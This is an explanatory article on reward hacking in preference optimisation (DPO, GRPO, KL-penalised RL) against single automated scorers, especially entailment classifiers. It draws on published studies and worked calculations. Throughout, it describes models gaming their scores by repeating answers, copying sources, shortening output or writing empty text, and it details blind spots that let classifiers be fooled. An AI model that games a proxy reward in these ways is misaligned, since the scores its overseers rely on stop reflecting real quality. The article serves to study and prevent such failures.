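# Reward hacking and fluency loss when preference optimisation uses a single automated scorer

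## Training a language model against an automatic score

Developers can train a language model by having it generate many texts, scoring each one with a program, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. The program is called a *scorer*, and its score is the model's *reward*. A scorer usually measures a single property, such as whether a source document supports the text's claims, so the score can rise while qualities it doesn't measure get worse. The model may repeat itself, write clipped sentences, copy its source, or produce text with little content or broken grammar. These failures are cases of *reward hacking*.

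### An answer that explains and an answer that repeats

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, discuss a multiple-choice question from a set of Cardiff biology questions. Students must pick the statement that is true during high-intensity exercise such as sprinting. The correct option is that ATP, the molecule that cells spend as energy, "is generated anaerobically through substrate level phosphorylation using creatine phosphate". One of the wrong options is that glycolysis consumes oxygen. A readable explanation of the answer might run like this:

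A sprinting muscle uses up ATP faster than the blood can deliver the oxygen needed to replace it. Muscle cells keep a small store of creatine phosphate, which rebuilds ATP immediately and without oxygen by passing its phosphate group directly to ADP.

A degenerate output might consist of one line:

> ATP is generated anaerobically through substrate level phosphorylation using creatine phosphate.

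Only the explanation teaches a student anything. But a scorer that estimates only the probability that a text implies the correct option should give the repetition close to the maximum score, because every sentence implies itself. The explanation also implies the option, but only to a reader who knows that a direct transfer of phosphate counts as substrate-level phosphorylation. A small classifier may miss that link and score the explanation lower.

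Bao and colleagues scored two real model outputs for this question. One, which worked through the wrong options and rejected them, scored 0.001 out of 1. The other, from the model they had trained, scored 0.943. They attribute the high score to structured reasoning, but the output also contains the correct option almost word for word, so the score alone cannot show how much the reasoning contributed. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that using an entailment score alone yields "answer-repeating snippets".

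Researchers who evaluate explanations had met the same problem earlier with a different kind of scorer. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) studied metrics that rate an explanation by how much it helps a second model predict the answer. They tested these metrics on "vacuous rationales", sentences that merely join the question to its answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Two existing metrics gave such sentences quite high scores. *RORA* (2024) makes the same point about bad explanations that restate the label.

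### Entailment, premise and hypothesis

A text *entails* another if a reader who accepts the first would also accept the second. The first text is the *premise* and the second is the *hypothesis*. For example, "A dog running in the surf" entails "A dog is at the beach". An *entailment classifier*, or natural language inference (NLI) model, learns from many labelled premise-hypothesis pairs to estimate the probability that a new premise entails a new hypothesis. That probability is the *entailment score*. The classifier can be far smaller than the language model it helps to train. Bao and colleagues used a classifier with 184 million parameters, while their language models have several billion.

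When the scorer is an entailment model, the model being trained may write either the premise or the hypothesis. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a summariser with the news article as premise and the summary as hypothesis, so a summary scored well if it followed from the article. Bao and colleagues used the explanation as premise and the correct option as hypothesis. A summariser can easily raise its score by claiming less or copying a sentence from the article, while a model that writes explanations can do so by including the answer.

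### How a score becomes training

Training of this kind usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model receives prompts with example outputs and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Bao and colleagues used 13,211 explanations written by undergraduates as examples. Through SFT, a model learns to write like its examples, including their faults, but it does not learn which of two possible outputs is better.

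*Reinforcement learning* supplies that comparison. The model generates an output, the scorer gives it a reward, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-reward outputs more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that SFT works token by token, while training on feedback evaluates the response as a whole. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest of its group. An output's *advantage* is how much better or worse it scored than its group, and this sets the direction and strength of the update. In standard GRPO, every token of an output shares the same advantage. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, point out that a poor sentence inside a high-scoring answer therefore becomes more likely along with the good ones.

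Another method trains the model on *preference pairs*, each containing two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses a fixed set of these pairs to raise the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. The labels can come from human annotators, another language model acting as a judge, or an automatic scorer.

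Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built preference pairs with the scorer VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and checks each one against web search results. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and looked for the two that differed most in factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supported. They accepted a pair only if the lengths differed by no more than about a tenth. Accurate responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. Without the length rule, DPO therefore teaches the model to write much shorter answers. Gaps in what the scorer measures can thus bias the training data even when no scorer runs during training.

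Reinforcement learning and DPO both normally limit how far the model can move from a *reference model*, a copy of the model from before this stage of training, often the SFT model. In reinforcement learning, developers subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's, and it is especially large where the trained model favours wording that was very unlikely under the reference model. DPO builds the comparison with the reference model into its training objective, with a setting that controls how far the model may move. According to Lambert, most implementations of training on human feedback in 2026 use a KL penalty.

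The penalty protects fluency indirectly. The reference model was trained on ordinary prose and gives garbled text a low probability, so drifting into garble incurs a large penalty. The penalty protects less against short, bland sentences, which may be quite probable under the reference model.

### Why developers use automatic scorers

The most obvious reason to use an automatic score is price. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a label from an AI model costs less than one cent. Human feedback on summaries must also be collected again for each new task, as Roit and colleagues note, whereas entailment classifiers and the data to train them already exist. Speed matters too, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every output. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per response, which is already faster than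 a person could check dozens of claims by hand. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut that to under five seconds, making it fast enough to use as a reward during training.

The other reason is that people are poor at noticing some of the errors that matter most. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in 900 texts, most of them from language models, and asked a separate group to rate the overall quality of the same texts. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and contradictions of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the outputs and checked a sample of 300 themselves. They found that the crowdworkers had missed factual errors, especially in confidently worded text. The researchers' own labels are only an estimate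 of the truth, but the result gives developers a good reason to want a scorer that checks factual support and ignores tone.

In the same study, however, fluency errors were so rare in the outputs (below 1%) that they had no measurable effect on the ratings. Developers who start from a fluent model can easily take fluency for granted and leave it out of the reward. Human raters would presumably mark down a garbled answer without being told to, but an entailment classifier does not assess general quality.

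As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated preference data has little noise but more bias. Bias is more dangerous in training because random errors by many annotators largely cancel out, whereas a scorer that always overrates the same kind of text consistently pushes the model towards producing it.

### Reward hacking and fluency

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to stand for, or while making it worse. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) takes a similar definition from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wrote of "gaming" the flaws in a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise defines it as maximising a proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The term does not imply that the model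 intends this. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so a model comes to repeat its answer if doing so scored well.

Many writers connect reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the popular version of which is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A model that hacks an entailment reward may get excellent entailment scores on questions it has never seen, but those scores no longer reflect the quality of its explanations.

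*Fluency* means that text is grammatical, coherent and natural to read, regardless of its truth or level of detail. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. Hosking and colleagues, for example, limit it to grammar and spelling and count repetition as a separate error.

### Four kinds of damage

Papers on single-score training often use one name for several kinds of quality loss. Bao and colleagues, for example, use "alignment tax" for outputs that are short, repetitive and incoherent. These problems need to be distinguished because they have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

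*Broken or repetitive language* is fluency loss in the strict sense. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the signs that a training run has gone wrong. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a milder case. After a small model was trained on scores from a judge with a list of criteria, its result on a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58. In one of the model's stories, a run of stray symbols appeared in place of a length of time in an otherwise normal sentence.

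*Shortening* removes text but leaves the grammar intact. If the reward is the share of claims that are correct, one safe claim scores as well as fifty correct ones and is much easier to produce. Pham and colleagues trained a model to raise the share of its sentences supported by retrieved passages, and the average length of its answers fell from 74 words to 14.

In that experiment, the model also copied much more from the passages, with the share of words taken verbatim rising from 38.8% to 72.8%. A passage nearly always supports a sentence lifted from it, so copying reliably earns a high score. The copied text usually reads well because a person wrote it.

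*Empty content* is text that gives the reader nothing they asked for. Pham and colleagues give the example "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. An empty answer can also be long. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

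By these definitions, the one-line answer about ATP is short, copied and empty, but fluent. It would show fluency loss if the model wrote the line three times or dropped half its words. As it stands, it would pass a fluency test, and a word count would not flag the Leon Wildes answer.

### One signal, a flawed signal, or too much optimisation

Reward hacking and fluency loss could come from having only one signal, from flaws in that signal, or from optimising it too hard, and each cause calls for a different fix. If the cause is the lack of a second signal, adding a fluency scorer should help even if neither scorer is very good. If the cause is a flawed scorer, a better one should help on its own. If the cause is too much optimisation, a stronger KL penalty or stopping training earlier should be enough, without changing the scorer.

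There is some evidence for each. Roit and colleagues warn that entailment alone may not capture coherence or relevance, which a good summary also needs. Gehrmann's history of the field points to the quality of the scorer. Early rewards counted the words that an output shared with a human-written reference, and models trained on them produced disfluent strings of relevant words. Metrics that compared meaning reduced the problem significantly. Other evidence points to too much optimisation. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) found that models hacked their rewards once the researchers removed the KL penalty entirely. Lambert describes a typical curve in which real quality improves at first and then declines while the reward keeps climbing.

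These explanations overlap, because excessive optimisation does harm only when the scorer is flawed or incomplete. Flawed and incomplete scorers need different fixes, though. An entailment classifier that gives full marks to a repeated answer is scoring correctly, because the repetition does imply the answer. A more accurate classifier would give the same score, so the developer needs another measurement. If the classifier gives full marks to a garbled string that implies nothing, it has made an error that a more accurate classifier might correct.

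*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* reports that the KL penalty can itself push the output towards nonsense when the starting model is bad at the task. Pham and colleagues added a KL penalty to the training run that had produced so much copying. Copying stayed at its original level, but answers still shrank from 74 words to 60, and refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. A heavier penalty might have prevented those changes too, but only by keeping the model close to where it started.

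## What an entailment classifier rewards and what it misses

### From two texts to a reward

An entailment classifier receives the premise and the hypothesis as one input, with a marker between them. Most classifiers output three probabilities that add up to 1: one for entailment, one for contradiction, and one for "neutral", which means that the premise neither implies the hypothesis nor rules it out. The entailment score is the first of these probabilities. There is no class for text that isn't a proper sentence, so a garbled string also gets three probabilities that add up to 1, and nothing in this design forces its entailment score to be low.

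Other classifiers are language models that answer with a single character. Roit and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters that outputs "1" for entailment and "0" for everything else. Their reward was the logarithm of the probability of "1", whereas Bao and colleagues used the entailment probability itself. Both rewards rank outputs in the same order but weight improvements differently. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.09 to the plain reward and 2.3 to the logarithmic one. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 0.40 to the plain reward and 0.59 to the logarithmic one. The logarithmic reward therefore mostly penalises outputs with probabilities close to zero.

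Roit and colleagues gave this reward only at the last token of a summary, because the classifier is designed to compare two complete, grammatical texts. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers could flag an unsupported detail in a hypothesis that breaks off early. On fragments covering less than a third of the sentence, an ordinary classifier had an F1 score of 4.9 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right.) Extra training on fragments raised this only to 27.0, so short fragments are probably hard to judge even with such training. Still, a developer can't count on a classifier trained on whole sentences to score incomplete ones sensibly.

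### Why direction matters

Entailment runs one way. Suppose a news article contains this sentence:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge for six months of repairs.

With the article as premise and the summary as hypothesis, an entailment classifier should give a high score to "The council voted to close the Mill Road bridge for six months". It should also give high scores to "The council voted on something" and to the original sentence copied whole. Each added detail is one more thing the model could get wrong. Dropping a claim cannot make a supported summary unsupported, because a text that implies two claims also implies either one alone, but dropping a word such as "not" or "allegedly" can. The score does not measure whether the summary tells readers what they need to know.

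When the output is the premise and the correct answer is the hypothesis, as in the earlier question about ATP, the output only has to state the answer. Logically, adding text is safe, because a premise that implies the answer still implies it with another sentence attached. After stating the answer once, the model could repeat itself, trail off or list irrelevant facts without breaking the entailment. Real classifiers don't follow logic exactly, and extra text may well lower the probability they output. Still, reversing the two texts changes the reward a developer gets from the same classifier, and the kind of damage that reward encourages.

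A model that starts with a very low entailment score has a lot to gain from the shortcut of stating the correct option outright, whatever the reason for the low score. Before preference training, one of Bao and colleagues' models wrote biology explanations with an average entailment score of 0.056, though by their own measure of answer coverage the explanations already contained about 81% of the correct option. The researchers take the low scores as a sign that the reasoning was missing, but the classifier may be partly at fault, since similar classifiers have trouble with long premises.

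### Scrambled words

A scrambled sentence has no clear meaning, so a careful reader would hesitate to say that anything implies it. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested how classifiers label such sentences. They trained several classifiers on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs, and made 100 scrambled versions of each test pair, moving every word of both sentences out of its original place. One hypothesis about boats near bars and restaurants became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest classifiers in the study, still labelled the pair as entailment.

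RoBERTa-large labelled 90.6% of the intact pairs correctly. For those pairs, an average of 70.7% of the 100 scrambled versions kept the correct label, about twice what random guessing would give. The classifier was usually confident in these labels as well. For 98.7% of pairs, at least one scrambled version got the correct label, but this figure is less informative because random guessing among three labels would almost always succeed at least once in 100 tries.

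Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 scrambled pairs to two experts on entailment, who labelled 58% and 38% correctly. The comparison favours the classifier, since the researchers used only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, but it suggests that the classifier processed the pairs differently from people.

When a summariser trains against an entailment score, the source is fixed and only the summary can become garbled. Sinha and colleagues also tested this case by scrambling only the hypothesis, and an even larger share of the labels stayed correct. They also trained RoBERTa only on scrambled pairs, and it labelled 87.7% of normal pairs correctly, barely less than when it was trained on normal pairs. Most of MNLI can evidently be labelled from the words alone, so a classifier trained on it learns little sensitivity to word order.

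An entailment reward therefore penalises bad grammar only slightly. If a fluent summary scores 0.90 and a scrambled version scores 0.88, the fluent one gets only 0.02 more reward. A small gain elsewhere, such as from leaving out a risky detail, could outweigh that difference. Scrambling can even lead the classifier to the correct label. Among pairs that RoBERTa misclassified when intact but classified correctly in at least one scrambled version, it classified 38.3% of the scrambled versions correctly.

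These results come from text that researchers damaged on purpose, so they don't show that a model trained on an entailment score will start to scramble its sentences. A fluent model rarely produces scrambled text, and the KL penalty discourages it. The tests show that the reward can fail to penalise damaged text, but only experiments on trained models can show whether optimisation exploits this.

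### Teaching a classifier to reject scrambled text

One fix is to add the missing class, as Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) did in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION* by giving classifiers an extra label, "invalid". They kept half of the training examples normal. In the other half, they shuffled the text, either word by word or in chunks of two or three words, and labelled it invalid.

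The method worked well on text of this kind. A classifier trained this way on MNLI flagged 99.5% of pairs whose hypothesis had been shuffled word by word, and 94.8% when the shuffle kept three-word chunks together. It wrongly flagged only 1.4% of intact pairs. It also flagged about 94% or more of the shuffled pairs from ANLI, a harder collection that it had not trained on.

Used as a reward, a classifier trained to label shuffled text as invalid would give scrambled text almost no entailment probability. But the researchers shuffled the test text in the same way as the training text. A language model trained on this reward could fail in other ways, such as repeating a sentence five times or dropping every article, and the invalid class has no examples of these failures.

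As another fix, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled scramble fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal text. This improves the classifier but is still a problem if its entailment probability is used as a reward. Complete uncertainty among three classes means an entailment probability of about 0.33, while the fluent biology explanations in Bao and colleagues' study averaged 0.056. The two studies used different classifiers, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a developer would not want a scorer that gives nonsense 0.33 when honest attempts can score far lower.

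### Shared words and copying

If word order has little effect on a classifier's output, the classifier may be relying on which words the two texts share. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test for this, called HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

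McCoy and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on MNLI. The best, based on the language model BERT, was right at least 95% of the time when the answer was entailment. When the answer was non-entailment, its accuracy was between 4% and 16%, depending on the type of pair, compared with 50% for guessing. It misclassified every pair in which the two people had swapped roles.

The training data explain much of this. MNLI contains 2,158 entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and only 261 such pairs that aren't entailed, so a model that treats shared words as entailment is usually right on them. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. The improvement carried over unevenly to sentence types they left out of the added examples, with BERT getting all of the role swaps right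 but none of certain passive sentences. Forced invalidation also helped a little, raising accuracy from 0.6% to 38.1% on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise but doesn't follow from it.

A whole sentence copied from the source deserves its high score, so the copying that Pham and colleagues measured after training would be rewarded with or without the shortcut. The shortcut also gives undeserved credit to text pieced together from the source's words, including text that reverses who did what. A faithful paraphrase in new words doesn't get this extra credit. Both effects favour the source's vocabulary.

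When the output is the premise, the shortcut rewards mentioning the answer without asserting it. For example, HANS pairs the premise "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" with the hypothesis "The lawyer saw the banker". BERT classified only 22% of such pairs correctly, and 1% of pairs in which the premise joined two statements with "or". A classifier with this weakness could credit the explanation "Ice is less dense than water, or ice contains more salt" with either answer to why ice floats. The HANS sentences were short and built from templates, so these percentages may not carry over to whole explanations.

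### Long texts and single sentences

Classifiers also have a maximum input length. Bao and colleagues' classifier takes 512 tokens for the premise and hypothesis combined, or somewhat under 400 English words, and software usually cuts off the excess. Anything cut from the end of a long explanation has no effect on the score, whatever it contains. If the end of a source article is cut, correct claims based on it look unsupported, so the reward favours summaries of the opening.

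Trouble starts well before the limit, because the best-known training collections consist mostly of single-sentence pairs. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary. The document doesn't support the summary's last sentence, yet a classifier given both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Laban and colleagues then scored every document sentence against every summary sentence:

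| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Best support** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler of the two methods takes the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results, giving 0.67 here. The unsupported sentence is now easy to see. On a benchmark of six datasets, where guessing would give 50%, a classifier trained on MNLI detected inconsistent summaries with 56.4% accuracy when it compared whole texts and 70.3% when it compared individual sentences. It reached 72.1% both ways after a second collection was added to its training data, so better data can make up for much of the weakness on longer texts.

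Sentence scoring is clearly better at finding errors, but using it as a reward creates new ways to game the score. Laban and colleagues point out that deleting the false third sentence lifts the example's score from 0.67 to 0.985. Keeping that sentence and repeating the second one three more times would also raise the average, but only to 0.83. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would remove the reward for repetition, but not the reward for deletion.

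The averaging method also ignores how sentences fit together, so reordering a summary's sentences doesn't change its score, however confusing the result is. A sentence that combines facts from two parts of the document may also score badly, because no single document sentence supports all of it. Laban and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and it adds to a summariser's incentive to copy one sentence at a time.

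### Newer checkers

Most of these tests used classifiers from 2021 or earlier, which are tiny by current standards. Small classifiers still matter for training, where speed and cost are important, and Bao and colleagues used one in 2026. The alternative is to prompt a large language model to judge whether the source supports the output.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested both specialised checkers and a prompted language model. Adding fixed phrases with no factual content to summaries raised the scores from *SummaC* and several specialised checkers, often by more than switching to a more accurate summariser did. With most of the checkers, adding a random sentence from the source to a summary that contained an error raised the score at least as much as correcting the error. Neither change had much effect on the scores from GPT-4o-mini,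 which was prompted to rate consistency.

It is less clear how a large model would score scrambled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave language models worked reasoning, with all the words shuffled, for problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The models extracted the right answer 62% to 90% of the time, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. Judging entailment is a different task, but a checker that can work out what a scrambled summary was meant to say might well pass it unless it is also prompted to check grammar.

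Testing this on current models is complicated because a model that has memorised a benchmark could label a scrambled pair correctly from memory. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) damages text in 19 ways, including shuffling it and removing whole classes of words, and adds 368 newly written entailment pairs to control for memorisation.

Large models also use outside knowledge when judging summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements, each with one summary that matched the altered article and another that was true but contradicted it. The model rated the summary that contradicted the article higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were unaltered. Roit and colleagues suspect a similar fault in their own classifier. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, but the article had not mentioned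 his job. The classifier missed most of the unsupported details of this kind that human raters caught.

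## How preference optimisation drives text towards a scorer's errors

A scorer's mistakes do little harm when the model rarely writes the text that triggers them. Suppose a model answers one question in a thousand by repeating the correct option, and the scorer, an entailment classifier, gives that answer a near-perfect score. Few readers would see it before training. Training can make it the model's usual answer, and a calculation shows when.

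### The objective and its optimum

DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty share an objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a single prompt, training looks for the output probabilities p that maximise

> (average of r(y) under p) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here y is a possible output and r(y) is its score. The trained model produces y with probability p(y), and the reference model with probability p₀(y). KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is β points of score per unit of KL.

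If the model could take on any set of probabilities, the best one would be

> p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each output's reference probability by the exponential factor exp(r(y)/β). Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all possible outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every output, so it cancels in the ratio between two outputs' probabilities. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that this ratio equals the outputs' ratio under the reference model times exp(score gap/β). Fluency affects the result only through the reference probability p₀, unless the scorer also measures fluency.

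Real training only approximates this optimum and often stops well short of it, but the formula still gives the direction in which training pushes the model.

### Three possible outputs

Suppose a model can answer a biology question with a fluent explanation, a snippet that repeats the correct option, or something else. For simplicity, all other answers count as one output with one score. The explanation scores only 0.30 because the classifier misses a step in the reasoning.

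| Output | Score | Reference model | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent explanation | 0.30 | 90% | 92.8% | 57.0% | 0.2% |
| Answer-repeating snippet | 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 42.1% | 99.8% |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 9.9% | 6.8% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.1, the explanation's multiplier is exp(3), or about 20, and the snippet's is exp(9.5), or about 13,360. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 18.1 for the explanation, 13.4 for the snippet and 0.3 for the rest, so the snippet's share is 13.4 out of 31.7, or about 42%. The average score rises from 0.28 under the reference model to 0.29, 0.57 and 0.95 as β falls. A developer who looked only at the average score would pick the model with the lowest β, even though it almost never produces the explanation.

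The snippet becomes more likely than the explanation once β drops below about 0.096. If the snippet had started out a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, this threshold would only halve, to about 0.047, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of rarity.

A value of β also means little without the scale of the score. If the reward were the logarithm of the entailment probability, as in Roit and colleagues' work, the snippet's share at β = 0.1 would be 99% instead of 42%. A second reward would also change the multipliers if it scored the snippet and the explanation differently. Without a KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on whatever scores highest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

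### DPO with scorer-labelled pairs

DPO aims at the same optimum without running reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the score as β × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on Z. That term drops out of the difference between two outputs' scores, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a judge prefers one output to another with probability σ(score gap). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss for one preference pair is then

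> −log σ( β × [ log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)) ] )

The loss falls as the chosen output gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

A developer samples several candidates for each prompt, usually from the SFT model, and scores them all with an automatic scorer. A high-scoring candidate becomes the chosen output and a low-scoring one the rejected output. The developer drops the pair if their scores differ by less than some margin, since the difference may be noise. Training then lowers the loss over the remaining pairs.

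A wide margin can backfire. Among 10,000 prompts like the one above, with ten candidates each, about 6,400 would yield a pair in which the fluent explanation beats something worse by 0.20. Only about 100 would include the snippet, which beats the explanation by 0.65 and everything else by 0.85. A margin of 0.1 keeps all these pairs, but a margin of 0.5 keeps only the 100 or so with the snippet as the chosen output, so every pair in the training data favours repeating the answer. Real scores are spread more evenly, but a wide margin still selects for outputs that the scorer greatly overrates.

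Sampling more candidates has a similar effect. The snippet appears 1% of the time among ten candidates and 40% of the time among 512. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured accuracy on school mathematics problems when a reward model picks the best of many answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% by 512 candidates. They used the picks as final answers, not as training data, but a developer who always takes the top-scoring candidate as the chosen output selects in the same way.

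Scorer labels also fit poorly with the assumption behind the loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.65 means that a judge prefers the snippet 66% of the time, but a fixed scorer prefers it every time. The loss for such a pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap in probability widens, so DPO can push past the optimum that β was supposed to set. The updates do shrink as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found this weighting important because a simpler version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate.

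### Text outside the pairs

In online reinforcement learning, the scorer rates text that the model has just written. If an early update raises the snippet from 0.1% to 1% of outputs, the next round samples it, and can reinforce it, ten times as often. The model can then start producing variants that the reference model would almost never write, and the scorer may overrate those too.

Training on fresh samples helps when the reward is reliable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared two versions of a simpler method that trains a model on its own correct answers, one using answers from the initial model and the other using answers from the model in training. They performed about equally at first, but the second did better once the two models' outputs had diverged. If the scorer is flawed, however, fresh samples can keep exposing new errors that training then exploits.

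DPO with a fixed set of pairs has no such loop. If none of the sampled candidates exploits a particular error, no label rewards it. But the loss controls only the ratio between the chosen and rejected outputs, and says nothing about how much probability the two should have together. Consider two models trained on a pair with the snippet chosen and the explanation rejected:

| | Snippet (chosen) | Explanation (rejected) | Everything else |
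|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% |
| Trained model A | 75.1% | 15.0% | 9.9% |
| Trained model B | 0.05% | 0.01% | 99.94% |

Models A and B have the same loss, because both make the snippet five times as likely as the explanation. But model B writes the snippet less often than the reference model did, and nearly all of its output is text that nobody scored.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this can happen in training. They fine-tuned a small network on the preferred sequence from a single pair of short sequences, then trained it on the pair with DPO or one of two related methods. All three methods lowered the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of it to sequences outside the data. In a real language model, similar outputs share most of their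 computation, so this toy experiment can't show how far the text will drift.

Later papers disagree somewhat about where the lost probability goes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO update can shift probability from the rejected output to a third output that was already likely after SFT, which would often be another fluent sentence. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that improbable tokens dominate the updates, which could cause large shifts in unusual tokens. Those shifts would be worse for fluency. Either outcome could occur without showing in the loss.

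### GRPO's advantage

For a group of G outputs to one prompt, *DeepSeekMath* defines the advantage of output i as

> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the output's score, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a group of eight outputs has seven fluent explanations that score 0.30 and one snippet that scores 0.95. The mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the snippet's advantage is 2.65 and each explanation's is −0.38. The snippet's advantage would still be 2.65 if it had scored 0.31, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap when all the other scores are equal. In a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, a single snippet's advantage would be 7.9. About one such group in sixteen would contain a snippet.

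Lambert notes that prompts on which scores barely differ get larger advantages. This can turn a classifier's noise into a full-strength training signal. It can also help fluency, since a scrambled summary that scores 0.88 among seven fluent ones at 0.90 gets an advantage of −2.65, a heavy penalty for a difference of 0.02. But if the fluent summaries' scores range from 0.5 to 0.95, the scrambled one scores well above average.

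*DeepSeekMath* subtracts the KL penalty in the training objective and leaves the advantage unchanged. Because the score has already been divided by its standard deviation, the same coefficient gives a weaker penalty than it would on the original score. With a standard deviation of 0.21, a coefficient of 0.04 acts roughly like β = 0.009 on the original score, far below the value at which the snippet takes over in the three outputs above. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division, as some later versions of GRPO do.

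### Training past the best point

The standard demonstration that a score can rise while quality falls comes from reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Optimising too hard lowered the gold score, and how the score changed depended on the optimisation method and the size of the proxy.

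DPO never queries a reward model during training, so it was less obvious that it would behave the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties (low β), the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

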